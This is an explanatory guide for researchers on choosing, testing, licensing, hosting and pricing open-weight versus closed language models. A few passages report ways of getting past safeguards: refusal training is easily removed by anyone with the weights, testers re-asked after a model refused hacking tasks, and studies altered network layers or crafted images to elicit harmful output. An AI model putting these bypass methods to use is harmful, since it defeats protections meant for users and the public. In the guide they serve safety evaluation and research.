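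Medical researchers have a stronger reason to make such comparisons, because hospitals often can't send patient records to a company. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, open-weight models extracted structured information from pathology reports with nearly perfect accuracy, equal to GPT-4's. The researchers were not yet satisfied with the quantized versions, which store their weights in fewer bits to fit on an ordinary laptop. A model's published score may not apply to the quantized version a researcher can run.

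*Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* compared 15 open-weight models with GPT-4o on 1,933 cases from Eurorad, a public library of radiology cases. Each model received the patient's history and the imaging findings and proposed possible diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis was among the first three. GPT-4o did best, closely followed by Llama-3-70B. Because any of the models might have been trained on the Eurorad cases, the researchers added 60 unpublished brain scans from a hospital, and the same two models ranked first and second.

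Open-weight models do not always perform as well as commercial ones. *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* tested five commercial and four open-weight models on Chinese reports and found that the commercial models wrote better summaries. The open-weight models also refused, stopped halfway, repeated themselves or answered in English, which the commercial ones almost never did. The open-weight models tested were early ones, such as ChatGLM and Baichuan, and the best current ones are much stronger, but researchers can still get unusable answers. Hilbig found that putting several items in one prompt usually made local models faster but caused some models to return invalid labels on some tasks.

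Most of the models in these medical studies are now old, so the studies are better evidence about tasks than about particular models. A closed model often has little advantage over an open-weight one in sorting text and extracting facts, but it can have a larger advantage in long summaries and multi-part judgments.

### Running the comparison on one's own sample

Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and test them on a hand-labelled portion of their own data. They don't consider public benchmarks a substitute for this test. A benchmark of "moral" judgment, for example, may rest on the opinions of a few crowd workers, and its categories may not match a sociologist's.

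The sociologist with 12,000 answers about why people left their jobs has already labelled 500 of them by hand. She can use 100 of these to write prompts and choose among the candidate models, then test the chosen model once on the other 400. If she used the same 400 answers both to pick the best of five models and to report its score, luck would inflate that score.

A researcher might compare three open-weight models of different sizes, one closed model and a list of keywords. Word lists and search patterns cost nothing to rerun, and Stoltz and colleagues cite evidence that they beat language models on some tasks. She should work equally hard on the prompts for every model, because researchers often neglect the method they expect to lose. Stoltz and colleagues describe a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning was faster at solving certain equations, 60 of which had understated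 how well the older methods did.

She counts a refusal or an invalid label as an error, because she would have to fix it by hand. Suppose the final test gives these invented results:

| | Open-weight model right | Open-weight model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed model right** | 330 | 38 |
| **Closed model wrong** | 20 | 12 |

The closed model is right on 368 answers (92%) and the open-weight model on 350 (87.5%). Only the 58 answers on which exactly one model was right bear on the difference. If b is the number that only the closed model got right, c the number that only the open-weight model got right and n the size of the sample, the difference and its 95% margin are

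difference = (b − c) / n = 18 / 400 = 4.5 points

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 3.7 points

The closed model's true advantage is therefore probably between about 1 and 8 points. If she had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 5 points, 400 answers would be too few to show whether the open model's loss is within that limit. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,400 hand-labelled answers.

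She may not need to. She wants to know how many people left over pay, and she can correct that share for the model's mistakes:

corrected share = model's share in all answers + (hand-labelled share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

If the open-weight model assigns "pay" to 31% of all 12,000 answers and 30% of the sample, but she assigns it to 26% of the sample, the model's share is 4 points too high on the sample and the corrected share is 27%. This correction works with any model, as long as the sample is random and she didn't use the sample to write the prompt. A more accurate model only makes the estimate more precise. If the model and her labels disagree about "pay" on 6% of the sample, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, compared with 4.3 points for the 400 hand labels alone. A few points of accuracy are therefore a weak reason to prefer a closed model for a study of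 shares and trends. They matter more if she needs each label to be right, for example to choose people for follow-up interviews.

Some tasks have no labels to compare a model's output with. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) tested proofreading by inserting 397 errors into 120 reports. The errors were of five kinds, including typing mistakes, wrong numbers and conclusions that didn't fit the findings. Because the researchers knew where the errors were, they could count how many each model found. Planted errors are tidier than real ones, so a model's score may overstate how many errors it would catch in a hospital.

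### What a licence allows

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence determines what they may do with it. Stoltz and colleagues list four freedoms from the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. People must be able to use a system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it, with or without changes. Meta restricts how people may use Llama, so it doesn't qualify as open source. OpenAI released GPT-OSS under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence.

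Most of the licence restrictions target companies. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* reports that Kimi K2.6's licence requires a product to display the model's name once it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A university department will not reach either figure, but a research team should still check whether the licence allows it to use the model for its purpose, archive a copy of the weights, and publish a version that it has trained further. The team should read the licence itself, because summaries disagree. For example, Epoch AI's database lists Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted despite the display clause.

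Under the EU's AI Act, a model with an open-source licence may also be exempt from some reporting duties. Stoltz and colleagues cite this as one reason for "open-washing", in which a company calls its model open to improve its reputation or legal position without releasing the parts that would justify the claim.

### What hidden training data prevents

Mozilla checked 16 prominent open releases, and none came with the detailed description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The definition does not require the data itself.

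Researchers need a model's training data to find out whether it included their test questions. Stoltz and colleagues give the example of a problem from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, that contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model given "Jerica is" continues with the rest of the phrase, it has almost certainly memorised the problem. In research they cite, a small Qwen model reproduced every five-word sequence in 223 of the problems, so its score on those problems was poor evidence that it could do arithmetic.

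A researcher can try the same check on her own test by giving a model the first half of each question. She should drop any question the model completes word for word. The model may still have been trained on the others, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. It is safer to write new questions or to use documents that have never been online, as the radiologists did with their 60 brain scans.

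Undisclosed training data also leaves questions of consent and copyright unanswered. An ethics board can't establish whether it included posts from a patients' forum or a living novelist's books. Releasing a model's weights does not reveal its training data, so a researcher who objects to closed models on these grounds has the same reason to object to most open-weight ones.

Publishing the data can also cause problems. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained its Pythia models on The Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection that it published but no longer distributes directly because of copyright problems. It now offers a replacement, the Common Pile. Some communities have good reasons not to publish. Mozilla's report describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence written to keep the recordings with the people who gave them. A rule that good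 research models must have fully public training data would exclude that project.

### Fully open models

A few organisations release their models' training data and code as well as the weights. They include the Allen Institute for AI with Olmo, EleutherAI with Pythia, the LLM360 project and a Swiss public consortium with Apertus. Researchers can use these models to study questions that they could not answer with the weights alone.

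| Question | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Will the same model give the same labels in three years? | The weights |
| Did the model see these test questions? | The training data |
| When in training did the model learn this? | Versions saved during training |
| Would it behave differently without certain texts? | The data, the training code and enough computing power to train again |

For Pythia, EleutherAI trained 16 models of various sizes on the same texts in the same order and saved versions during training. A linguist studying how many times a rare verb form must appear in the training data before a model uses it correctly can count its occurrences and test each saved version. With Llama or Qwen, she could test only the finished model.

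Fully open models usually perform somewhat worse, as the psycholinguists found, and Stoltz and colleagues doubt that non-profits can keep up with companies, given what a single training run costs. The sociologist can easily measure the difference on her own task by including Olmo in the test on hand-labelled answers. If Olmo scores within her chosen margin, she has a model whose training text she can search. If it falls short, she can report a stronger open-weight model as her main result and use Olmo for questions about training data.

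### What researchers do with the weights

Labelling only requires giving a model text and reading the text it returns, so researchers who have the model's weights may make little use of that access. Other studies depend on it. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a survey from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reviewed about 550 of the most-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families in their title or abstract. It found that 258 of them required access to weights.

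| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Training a model further on chemistry questions |
| Examination | 27% | Tracking how particular training examples change the weights |
| Compression | 27% | Storing the weights in less memory |
| Modification | 16% | Altering single layers of the network |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Feeding Llama 2 a large collection of medical articles |
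| Combination | 8% | Joining a text model to an image model |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Timing a model on different processors |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Miller and colleagues then reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, mostly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that researchers did almost nothing with the models except send them prompts. The reviewers had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

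These figures do not measure how often researchers need weights. Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. Most of the papers in the survey were about AI, so the sample probably includes few historians or nursing researchers.

Fine-tuning is the use most likely to interest researchers outside computer science. The team shows the model examples with the right answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

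loss = −log P(correct label | text)

The loss is 1.61 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 once training has raised that probability to 0.9. Researchers at Ohio State University trained several open models on a set of chemistry questions in this way, and one of them then beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. The sociologist could try the same with another thousand hand-labelled answers, which might close the gap of 4.5 points. She would still need to test the model on her 400 untouched answers to see whether it had.

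Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API. Miller and colleagues object that customers learn little or nothing about how the company does the fine-tuning, which weakens any scientific conclusion. Customers also cannot try their own training methods. In 2021, Stanford researchers introduced prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task while leaving most of its weights unchanged. They demonstrated it on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released openly, and their paper has more than 4,000 citations.

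Examining a model means looking at the numbers inside it while it runs. In one study that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers altered individual layers of a network and observed how its answers to unethical requests changed. Even a small change to one layer could produce harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Another team used its access to a model's internals to craft images that made the model write what an attacker wanted more than 80% of the time. This access helps people find a model's weaknesses, but it also helps attackers exploit them.

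When a team changes a model, others can check the new version only if the team publishes its weights or the complete method for producing them. If the licence forbids this, the study loses much of the advantage of using an open-weight model.

### Risks particular to open weights

#### Political slant

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and those models can reflect the Chinese government's positions. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI reported that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. The US government had instructed CAISI to look for foreign influence in rivals' models, so a replication by researchers elsewhere would be valuable. The finding also concerns political answers, and a model that gives a slanted answer about Taiwan may still classify survey answers about job satisfaction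 well.

The risk applies to a political scientist who labels news about Hong Kong protests, and overall accuracy could hide it because the errors might fall on a small group of articles. She should add hand-labelled articles on the sensitive topics to her sample, check the model's accuracy on them separately, and run a second model from a different country. American open-weight models are a practical alternative, though Raschka estimates that the best of them is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

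Both open-weight and closed models reflect their owners' policies, but outsiders have fewer ways to investigate closed ones. With the weights, a researcher can measure the probability of each possible answer and try to train away any slant. A Chinese model running on the university's own machine sends nothing to its developer, though some people worry that it will send their data to China.

#### Removable safeguards

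The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests and ban accounts. AISI points out that a company permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's weights. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again.

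Supporters of open models argue that these models also help people protect themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt within a week but a hospital can't. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each before users had received the update.

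So far, the danger from open-weight models has been limited because they are less capable than closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. This gap gives defenders with access to the stronger models a few months to prepare. The danger is a reason for caution about publishing a model trained for hacking or biology, but much less of a reason to keep a sociologist from downloading an open-weight model.

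When most research teams use an open-weight model, nobody else monitors the conversations. If psychologists build a chatbot on one for participants to talk to about depression, the team has to supply its own filter and monitoring, and a person who can step in. An ethics board should ask to see all of these. It should also ask whether the team has fine-tuned the model, and whether anyone tested its refusals afterwards. On the other hand, researchers who study jailbreaks can run their experiments without a company suspending their account.

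#### Developers who stop releasing weights

Alderson points out that Meta did not release the weights of its newer Muse Spark models, and that Alibaba increasingly releases Qwen models first, or only, through its API. Epoch AI's database lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only. Alibaba's shift matters for research because researchers use Qwen more than any other open-weight family.

Alderson's fear that the best open-weight models might disappear within a year or so has not come true. Mozilla reports that between July and September a major American laboratory returned to open weights, and the US government debated a ban and decided against it. Moonshot and Amazon released strong models in the following months. But a few companies made these decisions, and a change of strategy or government could reverse them.

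A study that is already under way is safe if the team has its own copy of the model. A link to Hugging Face offers less protection, because a company owns the site and a developer can take a model down. Stoltz and colleagues suggest storing models on Zenodo, a non-profit repository run by the European research organisation CERN. The team should save the weights, the tokenizer, the licence and a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) on the day it downloads the model. Research programmes that depend on future versions of a model are at greater risk. A group that plans to track successive Qwen models over five years should include a second family from the start, so that it still has a series to follow if Alibaba stops publishing.

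## Running an open-weight model and comparing the cost

A researcher who has found an open-weight model that labels her sample well enough still needs a computer that can run it. The model's weights have to fit in the memory of one or more graphics cards (GPUs), and the space they take is easy to calculate:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's A100 and H100, two common data-centre cards, usually have 80 GB each, so the 16-bit version needs two cards and the 4-bit version fits on one. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), going from two cards to one can speed a model up more than the smaller weights do, because the cards no longer exchange data.

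The card also needs memory for the text the model is processing. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, ran models on hospital records of up to about 27,000 tokens. Their 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B used up to 54 GB, about 50% more than the formula gives. Anyone working with whole books or long transcripts should allow for this extra memory.

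The strongest open-weight models are too big for most laboratories to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, or 18 cards of 80 GB. Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, measured the actual files at 1,561 GB, so the weights alone need 20 such cards. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, reports that the model barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 cards and needs at least 16 B200s. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, at $64 an hour.

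Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token (104 billion, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page). This makes the model much faster than its size suggests, but it doesn't much reduce the memory required, because the next token may use different weights.

### What quantization costs in accuracy

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software also stores a scaling factor for each group of weights. The rounding shifts the model's probabilities a little and sometimes changes its answers.

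*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises the largest test of quantization, in which Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. One 8-bit format caused no measurable drop in scores, and another lowered them by 1% to 3%. A 4-bit format came close to the 8-bit ones in many tests.

The Finnish hospital study had more uneven results. Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked each model 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients, such as whether a patient had received treatment before surgery, and compared the models' answers with experts' answers.

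| Model | Correct at 16 bits | Correct at 8 bits | Correct at 4 bits | Peak memory, 16 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% | 148 → 54 GB |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% | 148 → 54 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 62 → 21 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 23 → 13 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% | 15 → 10 GB |

At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-70B got about 53 more questions wrong than at 16 bits, and the closely related Llama-3.3-70B got about 171 more wrong. Both models collapsed at 8 bits, which is stranger because 8 bits should lose less than 4. Qwen3-30B-A3B barely changed at 8 bits, so the cause is probably the particular rounding method or its software. A hospital that chose 8 bits for either Llama model as the cautious option would have ended up with a much worse system than one that chose 4.

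*Towards Green AI* (2026) found that larger models tolerate 4-bit rounding better than smaller ones, because they have more redundant weights to absorb the errors. The Finnish results only partly fit this pattern. At 4 bits, the two smallest models in the table lost six or seven points and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost one, but Llama-3.3-70B lost ten. Testing a model is therefore more reliable than judging by its size.

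If memory is the limit, a larger model at 4 bits is usually better than a smaller one at 16 bits. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models gave the best results for a fixed amount of memory, and that below 4 bits the extra weights that fit generally no longer made up for the rounding error. In Finland, the 4-bit Qwen3-30B-A3B used 21 GB and got 94.1% right, while the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B used 23 GB and got 79.9% right.

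Kimi K3 does not have a more accurate 16-bit version, because Moonshot applied the 4-bit rounding during training. For most other models, outsiders make the quantized versions, often several per model. The researcher should run her test on hand-labelled answers with the exact file she will use in the study.

### Where to run the model

| | Own machine | University or national cluster | Rented cards | Hosting company |
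|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | About $2,000 for a consumer card, $25,000–35,000 for an H100 without a server | Often free to the researcher | Mostly $2–7 an hour for an H100 | By the token |
| **Control** | Complete | Complete with an allocation of cards; limited on a shared service | Complete while the rental lasts | Little; the host can change the model |
| **Data** | Stay in the laboratory | Usually stay in the institution or a public data centre | Sit on a cloud company's computer | The host receives every prompt |
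| **Staff time** | High, and it continues | Low on a shared service | Days to set up | Hours |
| **Who can get it** | Groups with an equipment budget | Members of the institution, or researchers in the country | Anyone who can pay, when cards are free | Anyone who can pay |

#### A laboratory's own machine

The consumer card in the table is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) gives its price as $2,000, though it may have risen since. The 4-bit Qwen3-30B-A3B would fit on it, so a small laboratory can own the hardware to run a model that did as well as any in the hospital study. A single H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), and a server with eight costs $200,000 to $320,000, according to GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting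 or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026). Both companies rent out cards, so they have a reason to make buying look expensive.

Somebody has to install the software, keep it secure and repair it. In many departments a doctoral student does this, and the machine becomes hard to use when the student leaves.

#### University services

Some universities now run open-weight models as a shared service. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) describes what people who run or use such services in the Netherlands reported at a workshop in March 2026. Nebula, at VU Amsterdam, serves several open-weight models from two graphics cards and has handled up to about 35 simultaneous users. TULIP, at Delft University of Technology, uses three cards. A few cards can serve many people when most of them send only an occasional question. SURF, the Dutch universities'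 shared computing organisation, is piloting a national service.

Staffing is the harder part. Blablador, a service run from the Jülich research centre in Germany, began largely as one person's work, grew to a team of four and is hiring more. After agents became common, it had to limit how many requests each user could send. Ahmed and colleagues also found that project grants often pay for such services, and that there is no settled way to fund them for a whole university.

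A university service can retire a model too. Ahmed and colleagues list how long to support each model as an unsettled question for operators. Losing access this way does less damage than losing a closed model, because the team can run the same weights elsewhere. Researchers should still ask when support will end before they start, and how the service is maintained, since some services promise only best-effort maintenance.

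#### National computing

In the United States, researchers can apply for free computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, counts more than 800 projects since the pilot began in 2024. Bruch (2026) reports that the agency is spending $35 million over five years on a permanent operations centre in San Diego.

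NAIRR applicants send a form and a three-page request, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. Requests that arrive by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of the next month, so one sent on 16 January may wait until the end of March. A start-up allocation lasts about three months and a full one about twelve. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* says the programme has also offered credit for OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, so it can pay for the closed-model side of a comparison.

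European researchers can apply for time on the supercomputers of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and British ones to the UK's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol. Supercomputer time usually doesn't include a ready-made service for running models. Discoverer, a EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria, publishes a step-by-step guide, *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago does provide a service, keeping models running for its researchers. *FIRST* (2025), which describes the service, reports 76 users and more than 10 billion generated tokens since July 2024.

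The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project led from Northeastern University, suits researchers who study how models work inside. It hosts large open-weight models and lets people read and alter their internal values over the internet. A linguist can therefore examine a model that her department could not run itself.

#### Rented cards

Cloud companies rent out the same H100 for about $2 to $12 an hour, with a market median near $3.39 (Narahari, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, 2026). Patil, whose measurements appear below, paid Microsoft's Azure the equivalent of $6.98 an hour. Availability can be a bigger problem than price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that hourly rentals of every type of card had sold out early in the year, and that the price of a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. A team that needs cards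 in a particular week should reserve them.

#### Hosting companies and the CUNY AI Lab

The CUNY AI Lab runs nearly all its applications on open-weight models without owning the machines. It pays by the token to use models hosted by Amazon Bedrock, Cloudflare and OpenRouter. The City University of New York has about 225,000 degree-seeking students on 25 campuses, and the lab decided that it could not sustain commercial prices at that scale. It works within a fixed budget and can change hosts while keeping the same models. When the lab described its approach in July 2026, one set of tools still used Claude.

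Output prices that month, which the lab charted, show why the lab chose this route. A million output tokens cost $0.87 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, $3.49 on Kimi K2.6 and $4.40 on GLM-5.2, compared with $12 to $30 on four closed models. But the chart leaves out the closed companies' small models, and the cheapest of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, now cost $0.50, less than DeepSeek. The chart still supports choosing open-weight models over flagships, but it is no longer good evidence that open-weight models are the cheapest option.

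A researcher who uses such a service for measurement needs to know which host answered each request, because hosts sometimes change a model without announcing it.

### Keeping data on one's own machines

Data protection can be a good reason to run a model locally even when it costs more. Saukkoriipi and colleagues kept the patients' records within the hospital and ran every model offline. In the Netherlands, privacy officers often have to review each commercial API key separately, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as a recurring burden that pushes institutions towards hosting models themselves.

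The MIT economist Frank Nagle calls it a misconception that open-weight models make private data public. The weights themselves don't, but some models also come with program code that could, and the command that vLLM recommends for Kimi K3 includes a setting that lets such code run. A careful team working with interview transcripts downloads everything it needs, disconnects the machine from the internet and only then loads the data.

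Nebula, a university service, offers one access point that can pass requests to its own models or to outside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This is convenient, but a student who picks the wrong model from the list could send a confidential transcript abroad. Nebula's operators record token counts but deliberately don't record conversations. Other operators may keep more, since detailed logs help them fix faults, so an ethics board should ask what a service records and who can read it.

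With rented cards, the transcripts are stored on a cloud company's disks, so the team needs a contract that covers personal data and a plan for deleting the transcripts. A hosting company receives every prompt, just as the provider of a closed model does. If the request goes through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the board has to check both the reseller's terms and those of the company that runs the model.

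Keeping records on site does not improve the quality of a model's answers. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found clinically significant errors in 2.9% of their best model's outputs.

### Pricing the labelling study

The political scientist's study makes 15 passes through 50,000 newspaper articles, for a total of 750,000 requests and 750 million input tokens. The output is 37.5 million tokens with short answers alone, and 787.5 million if the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per request. With reasoning, the closed-model bill was $469 on the smallest models and $37,500 on the largest.

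Suppose she rents one H100 and runs Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mid-sized model that did well in Finland. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured an 8-bit version on that card generating 9,271 output tokens a second while also reading twice as many input tokens.

- With reasoning: 787,500,000 / 9,271 = about 85,000 seconds, or 23.6 hours
- Without reasoning: 750,000,000 / 18,542 = about 40,000 seconds, or 11.2 hours

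Both times are probably slightly too long, because her requests would have a lighter mix of reading and writing than Patil's. They assume she sends a great many requests at once, which is easy when all the articles are ready.

| Route | Short answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rented H100 at $3.39 an hour | $38 | $80 |
| Rented H100 at $6.98 an hour | $78 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro from a hosting company | about $160 | about $820 |
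| University service or NAIRR | nothing, if she gets access | nothing, if she gets access |

The row for DeepSeek assumes that input costs a fifth as much as output, a typical ratio according to Patil. Other measurements give similar rental figures. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates about $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens for a model with eight billion weights on a rented A100. At those prices, the study would cost $46 without reasoning or $219 with it. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) reports $0.054 per million tokens for a small model on one H100 that read long prompts and wrote very short answers, much as in labelling. At that price, the study would cost $43 without reasoning.

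On her own RTX 5090, she would pay mainly for electricity. At Pan and colleagues' speed of 180 tokens a second, the version with reasoning would take about seven weeks and $105 of electricity. That seems to be the speed for one request at a time, and a well-configured card that handles many at once should be far quicker.

These bills cover only the hours when the card runs at full speed. If she rents it for another 24 hours while she installs software and finds out why half the answers are empty, she adds $81, as much as the study itself, and her own time costs more than that.

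### When owning or renting beats paying per token

Running a model oneself costs something at the start, F, and then a small amount per text, m. An API costs nothing at the start and a larger amount per text, a. The two routes cost the same after

n = F / (a − m) texts

Assuming a hypothetical 20 hours of set-up at $50 an hour, the set-up cost F is $1,000. The cost per article with reasoning, m, is about $0.0001 on the H100 at $3.39 an hour.

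| Alternative | Cost per article with reasoning | Renting is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.05 | 20,000 articles |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro from a hosting company | about $0.0011 | 1.0 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.0006 | 1.9 million |
| The same small models at the half-price batch rate | $0.0003 | 4.9 million |

For the study's 750,000 requests, renting costs far less than using the top closed models but more than using the small ones. Which comparison is fair depends on accuracy. If Haiku 5.5 passes her test on hand-labelled articles, the fair comparison is with Haiku 5.5. If Fable 5.2 is the only closed model that passes, Qwen3-30B-A3B has probably failed as well, and its price is irrelevant. A team that already knows how to run models has almost no set-up cost, so renting is cheaper for it from the first few texts.

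#### Buying a card

Buying an H100 for $30,000 costs as much as renting one for 8,850 hours at the median price, which is just over a year of continuous use. The labelling study uses less than one day. A laboratory that uses its card a tenth of the time would need about ten years to recover the purchase price, excluding the cost of a server, power and staff. A university that pools the work of many departments can keep a card busy, so it has a much better case for buying.

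Pan and colleagues reached far more favourable figures. They calculated that a $2,000 card running Qwen3-30B would pay for itself in 2.5 months compared with using GPT-5, while a $240,000 machine running Kimi K2 would take 69 months. They left out staff costs and assumed that the card generates text at full speed throughout working hours.

Pan and colleagues assumed about 114 million tokens a month, two thirds of them output. That much text cost about $808 a month on GPT-5 but costs $42 on Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which are among today's smallest closed models. The card uses about $15 of electricity a month, so the time it takes to pay for itself rises from 2.5 months to more than six years, longer than many cards stay useful.

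#### Idle cards

Patil argues that most published calculators go wrong by assuming a busy card. The cost per million output tokens is

cost = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × output tokens per second)

and the last number depends on how many requests arrive. On an H100 at $6.98 an hour, a Llama model with eight billion weights cost $0.31 per million output tokens at full load, $0.79 at ten requests a second and $7.60 at one request a second. Across all the models he tested, the range ran from $0.21 to $15.25 on the same kind of card.

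With his mix of two input tokens for every output token, Haiku 5.5 costs $0.70 per million output tokens, including the input. His Llama model becomes cheaper than that at about 11 requests a second, or nearly a million a day. At the median rental price, it becomes cheaper at about half that rate.

Hardly any academic chatbot gets that much traffic. Suppose the psychologists who study persuasion recruit 500 people, who each send 20 messages over a month. Renting an H100 for the month would cost about $2,400, and it would sit idle nearly all the time. The 10,000 requests, at 2,000 input and 300 output tokens each, would cost $280 on Fable 5.2 and less than $4 on Haiku 5.5. If the psychologists want an open-weight model so that other laboratories can repeat the experiment, they should use a university service or a hosting company and archive the weights.

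By contrast, companies with heavy, steady traffic can pay less by running a model on their own hardware. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a commercial assistant costs about $6 million a year through a closed API and $200,000 on the company's own hardware, excluding engineers' pay. That assistant processes up to about 250 billion tokens a year, roughly 300 times as many as the labelling study used without reasoning.

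### Whether closed models cost more

The most often quoted figure comes from Nagle and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article from MIT's business school, reports their finding that closed models cost users six times as much as open ones on average. But the average prices in the same article, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, give a ratio of about eight.

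Nagle and Yue used sales on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, which made up about 1% of world spending on running models. Their averages partly reflect what people chose to buy, since someone who pays for a closed model often wants a flagship. They also made a fairer comparison by matching models on benchmark scores. Users who switched to an open model that scored higher than their closed one would have cut their costs by more than 70%. By that measure the gap is smaller, but closed models would still cost a little over three times as much.

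Closed companies then cut their prices sharply in mid-2026, and by October the comparison had shifted in favor of closed models. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the highest-scoring model available at each of 201 per-task budgets, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost. An open-weight model scored highest at 41% of the budgets in June and 3% at the end of October. Village attributes most of the drop to GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

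Village, a company that sells data tools, based its result on its own estimates of capability and cost, so the exact 3% deserves little weight. With a wider range of budgets, the share was 16%. The direction of the result is easier to believe because it fits the list prices. The price gap was already narrowing in July, when the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Village also scores models on public benchmarks, where open-weight models tend to do better than on private tests.

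Village looks for the strongest model at each price, though, while the political scientist wants the cheapest model that labels her articles well enough. Village's costs also come from hosted APIs, so they don't include the $80 rental.

The advantage has shifted often between open-weight and closed models. By Village's count, open-weight models came out ahead at 7% of budgets in mid-2025, 52% three months later and 26% in March 2026. A claim that either kind is cheaper may hold for only a few months, so grant applicants should compare prices again before the study starts.

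### Fixing and recording the run

Michaelov and colleagues warn that even with a downloaded model, a team can fail to repeat its own results if it changes the quantization, hardware or software.

"Llama-3.1-70B, 8-bit" is too vague a description, because different rounding methods produce different files under that label. The paper should name the exact file, who made it and the format. The team should archive that file as well as the original weights.

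The serving software needs the same care. Discoverer's guide tells users to pin vLLM to version 0.19.1 for stability. Different models often require different versions of vLLM, so many services package each model with its software in a container, a file that includes every component the program needs. When Kimi K3 was released, vLLM could run it only from such containers, which included unfinished versions of some components. A laboratory that doesn't save the container may be unable to rebuild it a year later.

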